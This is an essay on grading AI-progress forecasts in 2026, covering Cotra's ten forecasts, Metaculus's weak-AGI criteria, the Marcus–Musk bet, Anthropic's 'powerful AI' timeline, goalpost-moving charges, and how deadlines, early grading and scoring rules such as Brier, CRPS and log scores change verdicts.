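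A probability for 2025 also leaves out most of what the forecasters believed about timing. Someone who expected gold in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2060 could both have given 2.3% for 2025. They would get identical scores, even though the first would have been nearly right about the pace of progress and the second badly wrong. If the window had closed in June 2025, a month before the contest, both groups of forecasters would have looked excellent.

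Over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the olympiad result doesn't show that experts forecast better in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

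In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published ten forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For each of five kinds of task, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing an easier version by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If the probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

The deadline for the forecasts is 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2026. Cotra also capped the cost of running the AI at roughly what a person would charge for the same task. If a task was too expensive to test, Cotra would rely on friends who understood current AI well.

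Cotra graded all ten as of 13 August, with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives these verdicts:

| Task | Easier version (80%) | August verdict | Harder version (20%) | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
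| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Clearly not |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 IMO problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

In August, a strict grader would count two successes and a generous one would count five. Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than the forecasts implied. Grading early can bias the count. Cotra also pointed out that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

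The olympiad forecast was the clearest success. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits the first perfect AI score to the Chinese company behind the app RedNote, also called Xiaohongshu. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei's model also scored 42 out of 42. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted the model's answers to the organizers for grading and that nobody had helped the model during the test. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. An American investor gave the problems to four other leading models and said all four had scored 42.

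A perfect score made it unnecessary to decide which problem was hardest, but it came a year too late to count against Christiano's 4% forecast. His window closed with the 2025 olympiad, so he was right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest problem in time. If the window had included one more olympiad, 4% would have been a very poor forecast.

Pokémon is a slightly less certain success. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps spread over months, which is much slower than a child. In June, Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to what a ten-year-old would need. Nobody seems to have timed any ten-year-olds for the comparison. Cotra also compared the computing involved, using rough estimates of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a child's brain and 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token (a word or part of a word) that a leading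 model processes:

50 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations for the child  
1.8 × 10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 450 million tokens for the model

On these figures, the model could process 450 million tokens before using as much computation as the child. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, but unless the model used an enormous number of tokens, the comparison would reverse only if that estimate were far too high.

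The birthday party is harder to grade. An AI had to find a date, invite about 20 guests, track replies, and order the food, cake and decorations within a budget. Fable thought an AI had probably done this somewhere without anyone documenting it, while Sol thought it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but settled on "unclear", because AI might manage the job if someone took more trouble and spent more money than a child's party warrants. The January forecast was about what AI would be "able to do", so it could be correct even if nobody had held such a party. The cost limit makes grading a little easier, since an attempt that cost more than a human party planner would not count.

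For the wedding, Cotra was much more willing to treat the lack of a public example as evidence, because companies had an obvious commercial reason to automate wedding planning and Cotra would expect to have heard about the first automated case. The inference is sensible but weaker for a children's party, which few people would bother to announce.

The AI graders also needed checking. Fable initially graded the four-minute film as achieved, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

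One criterion changed between January and August. In January it was a win rate in Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game, "comparable to a top player". In August it became a win rate comparable to that of a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is easier to match. The change didn't affect the verdict, because the AI agents Cotra found had won six of ten games at the basic difficulty and none of 21 games two levels higher. But if an agent had matched a 50-hour player and not a veteran, the two criteria would have given different verdicts.

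### Letter against spirit

Cotra's harder mathematics forecast asked whether AI could write, "from scratch", a paper publishable in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The evidence was mixed in June 2026. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that the best AI had solved six of ten new research-level problems. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs.

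Cotra first decided that this was enough. Then several people replied that AI agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper by themselves. Cotra accepted that this made the forecast ambiguous, but said that it had been "mostly" about the mathematics and that it felt "beaten in spirit".

The letter of a forecast is what its words require. Its spirit is what the forecaster wanted those words to measure. Here the letter requires a publishable paper, and a proof that nobody can follow would not qualify. The spirit, on Cotra's account, requires research good enough for a top journal, whoever writes it up. (The 2016 survey's theorem-proving question has a similar problem with the words "routinely and autonomously".)

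The results of autumn 2026 widened the gap between the two readings. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional paper. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step.

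The proof far exceeds the spirit of Cotra's forecast, since a top journal would publish much less important results, but it falls short of the forecast's wording in two ways. First, the paper is missing. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Second, the forecast said "from scratch", and this sounds like a collaboration, although a remarkable one. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

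Other proofs were also hard to read. In early November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), a weekly column on mathematics and AI, carried the headline "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs". If people have to rewrite a proof so that other mathematicians can read it, AI has not written the paper, even if it found every step.

Since Cotra gave the paper a 20% chance, the two readings give very different scores:

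Spirit, if the event happened: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64  
Letter, if no qualifying paper appears by 31 December: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

Cotra chose the reading that gives the worse score, which makes the judgement easier to trust than Amodei's defence of his code forecast but doesn't settle which reading is correct. Yudkowsky handled the same problem better by rejecting the open-source rule years before the olympiad, so nobody could accuse him of changing the terms to suit the result. Cotra explained the spirit of the forecast only after AI had started proving theorems. It is probably fairest to record both verdicts, that Cotra clearly underestimated AI's mathematics but may have been right about the paper.

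Cotra does not seem to have graded the ten forecasts again since August. The olympiad and Pokémon results will still count on 31 December, and in early December AI still had a few weeks to achieve the others. More time may not help settle the birthday party forecast, because unless someone runs a documented test, Cotra's friends will have to judge whether AI could have organized one.

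## General AI: bundled criteria and the charge of moving the goalposts

Cotra made ten separate forecasts, so the unclear verdict on the birthday party did not affect the verdict on the olympiad. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a very wide range of work, are harder to split this way. Nobody can test a system on everything, so people who want a gradable forecast usually choose a few tasks to stand in for the rest. The verdict depends on how they combine the tasks and on whether anyone still accepts the list once AI has completed it.

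### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

The best-known list dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users to forecast a date. The question, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduced, requires a single system to meet four criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said that AI had met three of them, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). A strict grader could dispute two of the three:

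| Criterion | Mollick's verdict | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Met by GPT-4.5 | Not shown |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous sentences | Met by GPT-3 | Very probably met by later models |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Met by GPT-4 | Impossible to confirm |
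| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Not met | Not met |

Mollick credited three different models, while the question requires one system that can do everything. This is a small problem, because GPT-4.5 could presumably have passed the other two models' tests.

The SAT criterion requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, a limit that made sense in 2020. Companies have since trained their models on much of the public internet, which contains many more than ten, and they don't publish lists of the training data. A grader who applies the limit literally might never be able to pass a model on school mathematics, even one that can solve every problem at the olympiad.

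The Turing test criterion refers to a contest that last ran in 2019, but it can still be applied because it requires only a test "of the type" used there. Metaculus's administrators noted that Loebner judges had asked chatbots Winograd questions, and concluded that judges should be well informed and try to catch the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers the Turing test criterion the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, so their results satisfy Mollick's reading better than the administrators'.

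That leaves Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores an underground maze of traps. A leading model could probably learn it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But those games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps, so someone would have to run the test to be sure.

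The question can resolve without anyone running the tests. The developers can state, credibly and confidently, that an existing system could meet all the criteria. Otherwise, the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. Even so, a company has little reason to make a public statement about a 1984 video game. Alexander quotes a leading Metaculus forecaster who worried less about whether an AI *could* pass within a decade than about whether any AI would take all the tests "or get said statement".

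A question like this resolves on its slowest part, even if that part is the least interesting. Suppose that each of the four criteria has an 80% chance of being met by some date, and that the chances are independent:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

A forecaster could think each criterion will probably be met and still expect the question to stay open. The chances are linked because better models help with several criteria at once, so the chance that all of them are met would lie between 41% and 80%.

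The forecasts have changed a lot since 2020. Alexander reports that the median began at 2055, fell to 2033 after the release of GPT-3, rose again, and then dropped sharply in April 2022. At one point it was 18 October 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, but that date passed with the question still open. In late October 2025 the median was 17 October 2027. By mid-2026 Metaculus showed 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

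Metaculus also has a harder question about "general" AI. It requires an AI to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions on many subjects at expert level, solve programming interview problems and assemble a physical model. Between the same two dates, its median moved from June 2033 to November 2030, more than two and a half years earlier, while the forecast for the easier question moved only six weeks earlier. This suggests that by 2026 the forecast date for the easier question depended mostly on when someone would act to settle it.

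Changing who resolves the question creates different problems. Manifold's market on weak AGI relied on agreement among "industry experts" instead of Metaculus's procedure. One trader bet against it because of the Montezuma's Revenge and single-system requirements, although experts could have agreed that weak AGI existed without checking either. Another refused to bet because they thought industry experts were biased.

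In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, so his judgment alone would resolve the question. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave this about a 21% chance by 2050. A survey after the tournament asked instead whether cheap AI would be able to replace human labor completely or transform the world to a similar degree, and the median superforecaster gave that only a 13% chance by 2070. The two groups overlapped but were not identical, so the comparison is rough. Still, the extra 20 years should have raised the probability, and the stricter definition lowered it by more.

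### The challenge to Elon Musk

In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil's. Musk had not replied when the article was written, so there was no bet and nobody to resolve it.

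Marcus drew up five tasks with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and AI would have to manage at least three. If each task has an independent 80% chance, AI has a 94% chance of managing at least three of the five, compared with a 41% chance of meeting all four of Metaculus's criteria on the same assumption. A single unmet criterion can delay Metaculus's question indefinitely, while AI would have to fail three tasks to delay Marcus's.

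| Task | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and accurately explain the characters, conflicts and motives | Arguable |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Looks met |
| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not met |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert | Arguable |
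| Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | Looks met, unless "arbitrary" means every proof |

Nobody seems to have run Marcus's film and novel tests with agreed questions, so the verdicts on them are judgements about what leading models can do. A fair test would also need new works, because a model can learn a famous novel's plot from summaries.

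The evidence on code is better. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI has to rebuild existing programs. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one attempt got a perfect score, and for four more the best attempt scored over 99%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt a 16,000-line program for analysing evolutionary trees, in several programming languages, for $100 to $400. A generous grader could call this more than 10,000 lines of working code. But the models had an existing program to imitate, which is easier than working from a non-expert's description. Passing every test also doesn't prove that code has no bugs, and one perfect attempt doesn't show that a model can do this "reliably".

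The Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis proof shows that AI can write formal mathematics on an enormous scale. But it doesn't strictly show that AI can translate any published proof, since some leave out steps or contain mistakes.

A generous grader would say that AI has managed four tasks, enough for Musk's side to win years early, while a strict one who took "reliably" and "arbitrary" literally might accept none. My best reading of the table is that two tasks are met and two are close, so the outcome probably depends on how the grader treats films and code. "By 2029" could mean the end of 2028 or the end of 2029, but either way it is too early to mark Musk's forecast wrong.

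Musk also made a bolder forecast, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The AI Forecast Ledger marks it "Missed". His 2029 forecast should be graded separately, because missing the 2025 deadline doesn't resolve it.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic avoids the term AGI and forecasts "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, in which Greenblatt examined the forecast in autumn 2025, shows that the company and Amodei have worded it with very different degrees of confidence:

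| Where | Wording | When it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | It "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer | Never |
| Anthropic's submission to the US government, March 2025 | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Never |
| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "We expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Around mid-2027 |
| The same submission | It "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |

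The blog post attributes its "we expect" to Amodei's essay, which makes a weaker claim. Greenblatt thought the confident wording implied a probability of about 50% and the cautious wording perhaps 25%, and he used 50%.

Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such a system could use a computer as a remote worker would, and could work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

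Greenblatt turned the description into three abilities. Powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research and development without people, virtually all the remote work of a typical laboratory or company in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously has none of these abilities at the start of July 2027, he would call the forecast clearly false.

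Greenblatt's rule is generous because the forecast is clearly false only if AI meets none of the three criteria, while a bundle such as Metaculus's comes true only when AI meets every criterion. If AI could do AI research by itself in June 2027 but couldn't replace most office workers, the forecast would be neither clearly false nor fully true under Greenblatt's rule.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%. He found it unsatisfactory to wait until July for the answer, so he worked backwards to a timeline of milestones that someone with Anthropic's view might expect. Anthropic never endorsed these milestones. One of his measures was task length, the time a skilled person needs for a task that an AI can complete.

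**March 2026.** AI should usually succeed at tasks that take an engineer a day. METR had measured a task length of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, as akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded. Greenblatt assumed that the figure for messier work inside a company would be about half as long:

14.5 × 0.5 ≈ 7 hours

That is close to a working day, so the fast timeline was roughly on track. Greenblatt's own forecast was too slow. He had extended METR's trend and expected 16 hours by the *end* of 2026.

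In June 2026, AI should usually succeed at two-week tasks and make research engineers almost three times as productive. The MirrorCode results suggest that AI could do some very long tasks by July, but the tasks were self-contained programs with clear tests. Anthropic's staff estimated in March that AI made them about four times as productive, which would be well ahead of schedule if people judged their own productivity accurately.

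The forecast for September 2026 is that AI should usually succeed at tasks that take an engineer many months. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, which makes this forecast look doubtful.

AI is forecast to do virtually all research engineering in December 2026 and all AI research in February 2027. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it is this close.

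Progress therefore seems to have kept up with the fast timeline until about the spring and then fallen behind it, while remaining considerably faster than Greenblatt expected. He had said in advance that even if the fast timeline held until June, he would raise his 6% only to about 15%, because he expected the last steps to be slow.

Some parts of Amodei's description have already come true. "Prove unsolved mathematical theorems" was one of his examples, and few people would dispute it after the Riemann hypothesis. But he also listed extremely good novels, and the description as a whole covers most fields. The forecast will probably fail on its confident wording, but nobody can fairly mark it wrong in early December 2026. If it does fail, a 50% forecast loses to Greenblatt's 6% by only 0.9 bits. If it comes true, Greenblatt loses by about 3 bits:

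Fails: log₂(0.94 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 0.9 bits  
Comes true: log₂(0.50 ÷ 0.06) ≈ 3.1 bits

### Do sceptics withdraw a test once AI passes it?

People who complain about sceptics often refer to the "AI effect", in which people stop thinking that a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. The journalist George Johnson is a documented case. He named Go as a test in 1997 and changed his mind after AlphaGo won.

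If sceptics move the goalposts every time AI passes a test, no result can refute the claim that "AI isn't really intelligent". Simon's "visible future" has the same problem in the other direction. Moving the goalposts also makes tests less useful as warnings, because people who plan to act when AI passes one may then decide that it didn't matter.

The reply to this charge is that people learned something when a machine passed the test. Someone who plays superb chess is usually good at other things that need planning and concentration, so chess seemed a reasonable sign of general ability. Deep Blue could play superb chess and do nothing else. Nobody could have been sure that the link between chess and other abilities would fail for that machine until someone built it.

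The reply that each result shows only one narrow skill was very strong for Deep Blue and AlphaGo, but it is weaker for current models. The same system can now write software, do research mathematics and hold a conversation, so passing one test is again some evidence of how it will do on others. A sceptic who dismisses each result separately may miss what they show together.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a less clear case than Johnson's. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a way to study how AI agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out what to do. Astra scored 99.9% in September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the benchmark "saturated". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, called the result meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

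The foundation didn't break a promise by declining to call Astra AGI, because Henry and colleagues had offered the test as a test of one kind of intelligence. A critic could still say that a foundation that puts "AGI" in the name of its test should accept the result. The foundation did publish the score that Brockman was celebrating, but that score depended on the set-up. Astra got 99.9% when software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, but only 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up, which let it keep notes. A forecast that AI would pass 90% in 2026 would need to say which set-up counted.

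Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of general intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. This is a good objection to relying on one benchmark. He also said he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. By that standard, one odd failure is enough to deny that a system is AGI, much as one trick was enough to deny that KataGo was superhuman. The standard makes sense for judging worst-case performance, but a system could fail it and still do most people's jobs.

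Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, went further, saying that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. If she is right about the definition, graders can't rule that AGI hasn't arrived either, so sceptics' forecasts that it won't arrive by some date are just as ungradable as Musk's forecast that it will.

### Do developers lower the bar?

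The opposite charge is that companies loosen the definition until their latest product meets it. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major laboratory would claim by the end of the year to have developed AGI. Less than a year later, Brockman ended the press briefing for Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived".

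*'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the definition of AGI that OpenAI already had in its charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." People can argue about which work is valuable, as Rebecca Johnson pointed out, but "most" sets a high bar. OpenAI supported its announcement with benchmark scores and demonstrations in which Astra formatted a contract, built a 3D game and booked a tennis court. These are impressive, but they don't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, much of which is physical.

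Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), but he didn't argue that Astra met the charter's definition. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had been in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

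The timing supports the charge. While the contract gave the term legal consequences, OpenAI had a reason to use it carefully. Once those consequences were gone, an announcement had little downside for the company and attracted a lot of attention. Outside researchers were also less impressed by the evidence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports their warning that Astra's record scores relied on heavy optimization of its prompts.

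Brockman may still turn out to be right. He suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time", which is a forecast about a future judgement. The forecast has a rough window but nobody designated to resolve it, so he and his critics could both claim in 2028 to have been right.

### When a revision is fair

People should be able to change their minds about what a test measures, but it is unfair to grade an old forecast by the new criteria instead of the original ones.

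George Johnson passes this test because he still accepted that a computer had won at Go. The ARC Prize Foundation passes too. It can build harder benchmarks as long as it doesn't use them to deny that Astra scored 99.9% on this one.

Doubts about a test are fairest when people record them before AI passes it. One Manifold user worried that a model unable to develop new abilities might satisfy Metaculus's harder question. The user opened a market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, to forecast whether a system that did so would deserve to be called AGI. A small group of traders put the chance that the question was too weak at 76%. If AI meets the criteria in 2030, those traders can say it isn't AGI without anyone accusing them of inventing the objection afterwards. Metaculus should still resolve its question by its stated criteria.

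Brockman's announcement is weaker evidence because it reports only a feeling that the AGI era has begun. OpenAI is free to abandon its charter's definition, and Altman's complaint about the term is reasonable, but anyone who forecast AGI under that definition still needs evidence about most economically valuable work. A grader who accepted Brockman's feeling instead would be loosening the criteria in the forecaster's favor.

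Marcus may face the same test before the end of the decade. He and Wadhwa wrote that AI "would have to clear at least three" of the five tasks, which makes three necessary for AGI but does not quite say that three are sufficient. He could therefore consistently deny that an AI that completed three was AGI. But he also offered to pay on those terms, so he would have to concede the bet to Musk's side. If he refused to concede until a robot could also do the cooking task, he would be moving the goalposts.

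## How the choice of window changes a score

If Musk had accepted Marcus's offer, one of them would have won the bet. Forecasters who state probabilities are instead scored on how wrong they were. That score also depends on the window, so a different deadline can reverse the ranking of two forecasters even when everyone agrees on what happened and when.

### One event and three deadlines

Suppose that two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each think a milestone has the same chance of arriving in any year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. In this constant-chance model, the median determines the whole forecast:

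P(by year t) = 1 − 2^(−t ÷ median)

Ana's median is five years, so she gives the milestone a 50% chance by year 5 and a 75% chance by year 10. Ben's median is 20 years. The milestone arrives in year 6, and a grader works out their Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By year 3? | No | 34% | 0.116 | 10% | 0.010 |
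| By year 5? | No | 50% | 0.25 | 16% | 0.025 |
| By year 10? | Yes | 75% | 0.0625 | 29% | 0.50 |

Ben does much better on the two shorter windows and Ana does much better on the longest, although neither changed their forecast. Ana always gives a higher probability than Ben, so he wins on every window that closes before the milestone arrives, and she wins on every window that closes after it. This means that a grader who chooses the window after seeing the outcome also decides which of them wins.

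Averaging over several windows helps only if the grader chose them in advance. Over the three windows in the table, Ana averages 0.14 and Ben 0.18. If the grader adds "by year 4", Ana averages 0.15 and Ben 0.14, which puts Ben ahead.

### Grading before the deadline

Now suppose that a grader collects many questions of the form "Will AI do this within ten years?", and that each has a true chance of 50%. If the chance is constant from year to year, the share that has come true after five years is:

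1 − 2^(−5 ÷ 10) ≈ 29%

The other 71% are still open, and none of them can have failed yet. If the grader scores only the settled questions, a forecaster who always says 90% gets 0.01, and a calibrated forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. At the deadline, half of the questions have failed:

Always 90%: 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41  
Always 50%: 0.25

This is early-grading bias. The overconfident forecaster looks almost perfect after five years and much worse than a coin toss after ten.

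Counting the open questions as failures produces the opposite error. Only 29% of the questions would then count as successes, so the calibrated forecaster would look far too optimistic. Someone who always says 10% would score 0.24, slightly better than the calibrated forecaster, but their score would also rise to 0.41 by the deadline.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 random events and a perfect forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. Until every deadline had passed, even this forecaster's probabilities looked too low when judged on the settled questions. Of 2,018 settled questions on Metaculus, only 35 had scheduled dates still in the future, but including them made events appear to happen about 1.5 percentage points more often for the same forecasts.

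The bias can change the apparent direction of a forecaster's mistakes. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 questions about when something would happen in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them early, which makes it seem that forecasters had underestimated AI. Dillon then checked how many of the 41 the forecasters had expected to resolve by that date. They had given 11 questions at least a 25% chance, in three bands (25–50%, 50–75% and over 75%). Even the bottom of each band implies:

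4 × 25% + 2 × 50% + 5 × 75% = 5.75 questions

Only four of the 11 questions had resolved, so the forecasters now look slightly too optimistic. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and one of the open questions perhaps should have resolved already. The person who wrote many of the site's AI questions had told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones, but 18 months later he hadn't. So a question may still be open even though the event has happened.

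Early grading can also give away the answers when researchers test an AI system as a forecaster. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of asking a system in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question can already be graded in 2025, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer.

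The simplest remedy is to wait until a question's deadline has passed before scoring it, even if the event has already happened. Lehmann recommends this, as do Paleka and colleagues, although it means leaving some known answers out of the score.

A grader who can't wait can score every question at one common date, as long as the forecasters gave a probability for that date or a curve that implies one. In the example, the calibrated forecaster's curve gives 29% by year 5, while the overconfident forecaster's constant-chance curve, which reaches 90% by year 10, gives 68%. When all the questions are scored at year 5, the calibrated forecaster gets 0.21 and the overconfident one gets 0.36, so the scores rank them correctly five years before the deadline. If the forecasters stated only the ten-year figure, the grader has to guess the shape of the curve, and a forecaster who expected most of the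 progress in the last few years of the window could reasonably object.

Surveyors can avoid the problem by asking about a common date. The survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* asked people what scores AI would reach on five benchmarks by the same date, so every answer could be graded then, however fast progress was. Cotra's ten forecasts also share a deadline, although the August grading took place more than four months before it.

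Simple tallies have the same weakness. On 15 August 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger listed 12 claims, of which five had settled. It marked one as a hit and four as missed, and reported that 20% of settled forecasts had come true. The seven open claims don't count until they settle, so the final figure could be anywhere between:

1 ÷ 12 ≈ 8% and (1 + 7) ÷ 12 ≈ 67%

All five settled claims had target dates of 2025 or earlier, so early grading did not distort the 20%, but it could distort the next update. If a computer passes Kurzweil's test in 2027, the ledger can record a hit two years before it could record a miss. Another open claim, AI researcher Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is about a decade away, can be settled early only as a miss.

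A tally also doesn't reflect how confident each forecaster was. Yudkowsky gets credit for the ledger's one hit, the olympiad gold medal, though he had said only that its probability was at least 16%.

### Scoring every deadline at once

A grader can avoid choosing one deadline by scoring a forecaster's whole distribution over dates. The usual method is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(t) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by time t:

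CRPS = total of F(t)² over the time before the event + total of (1 − F(t))² over the time after it

Each term is a Brier score for the question "Will it happen by time t?" Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred (2023), in an analysis for Metaculus, point out that the CRPS is equivalent to averaging the Brier scores of all these questions. If the grader adds the scores without dividing by the length of the window, the result is in years. Someone who names a single date with certainty gets a CRPS equal to their error.

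When the milestone arrives in year 6, Ana's CRPS is 1.5 years and Ben's is 9.6, because his forecast leaves substantial probability on dates decades later. Most graders have to cut off the calculation at some year, and that cut-off is another window. With a cut-off at year 10, Ana still does better, scoring 1.2 to Ben's 2.4. With a cut-off at year 7, Ben does better, scoring 0.7 to Ana's 0.9, because the calculation covers six years in which his doubt was right and only one in which it was wrong. The order changes when the cut-off is at about seven and a half years. Scoring the whole distribution makes the verdict less sensitive to the deadline, but the grader still has to fix the cut-off in advance.

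The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the date on which the event happened. For a continuous curve, this means the curve's density, or probability per year, at that point. Ana's density at year 6 is 6.0% per year and Ben's is 2.8%, so she wins by:

log₂(6.0 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.1 bits

The log score needs no cut-off once the event has happened, but it gives no credit for a near miss. The CRPS does, scoring a confident forecast that was off by a week as an error of about a week. The log score also has no limit on how bad it can get, so one overconfident forecast can outweigh many good ones.

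### When the event has not happened yet

Forecasts about AI, like predictions of how long patients will live, often have to be judged before the full outcome is known. In a medical study, some patients may still be alive when the study ends, which statisticians call right-censoring.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, propose censoring the forecast in the same way as the data. The grader leaves the forecast unchanged up to the cut-off, combines everything after it into one outcome, "not yet", and then scores the result as usual. For the log score, this gives:

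Event happened at time t: −log₂(density at t)  
Not yet at the cut-off: −log₂(1 − F(cut-off))

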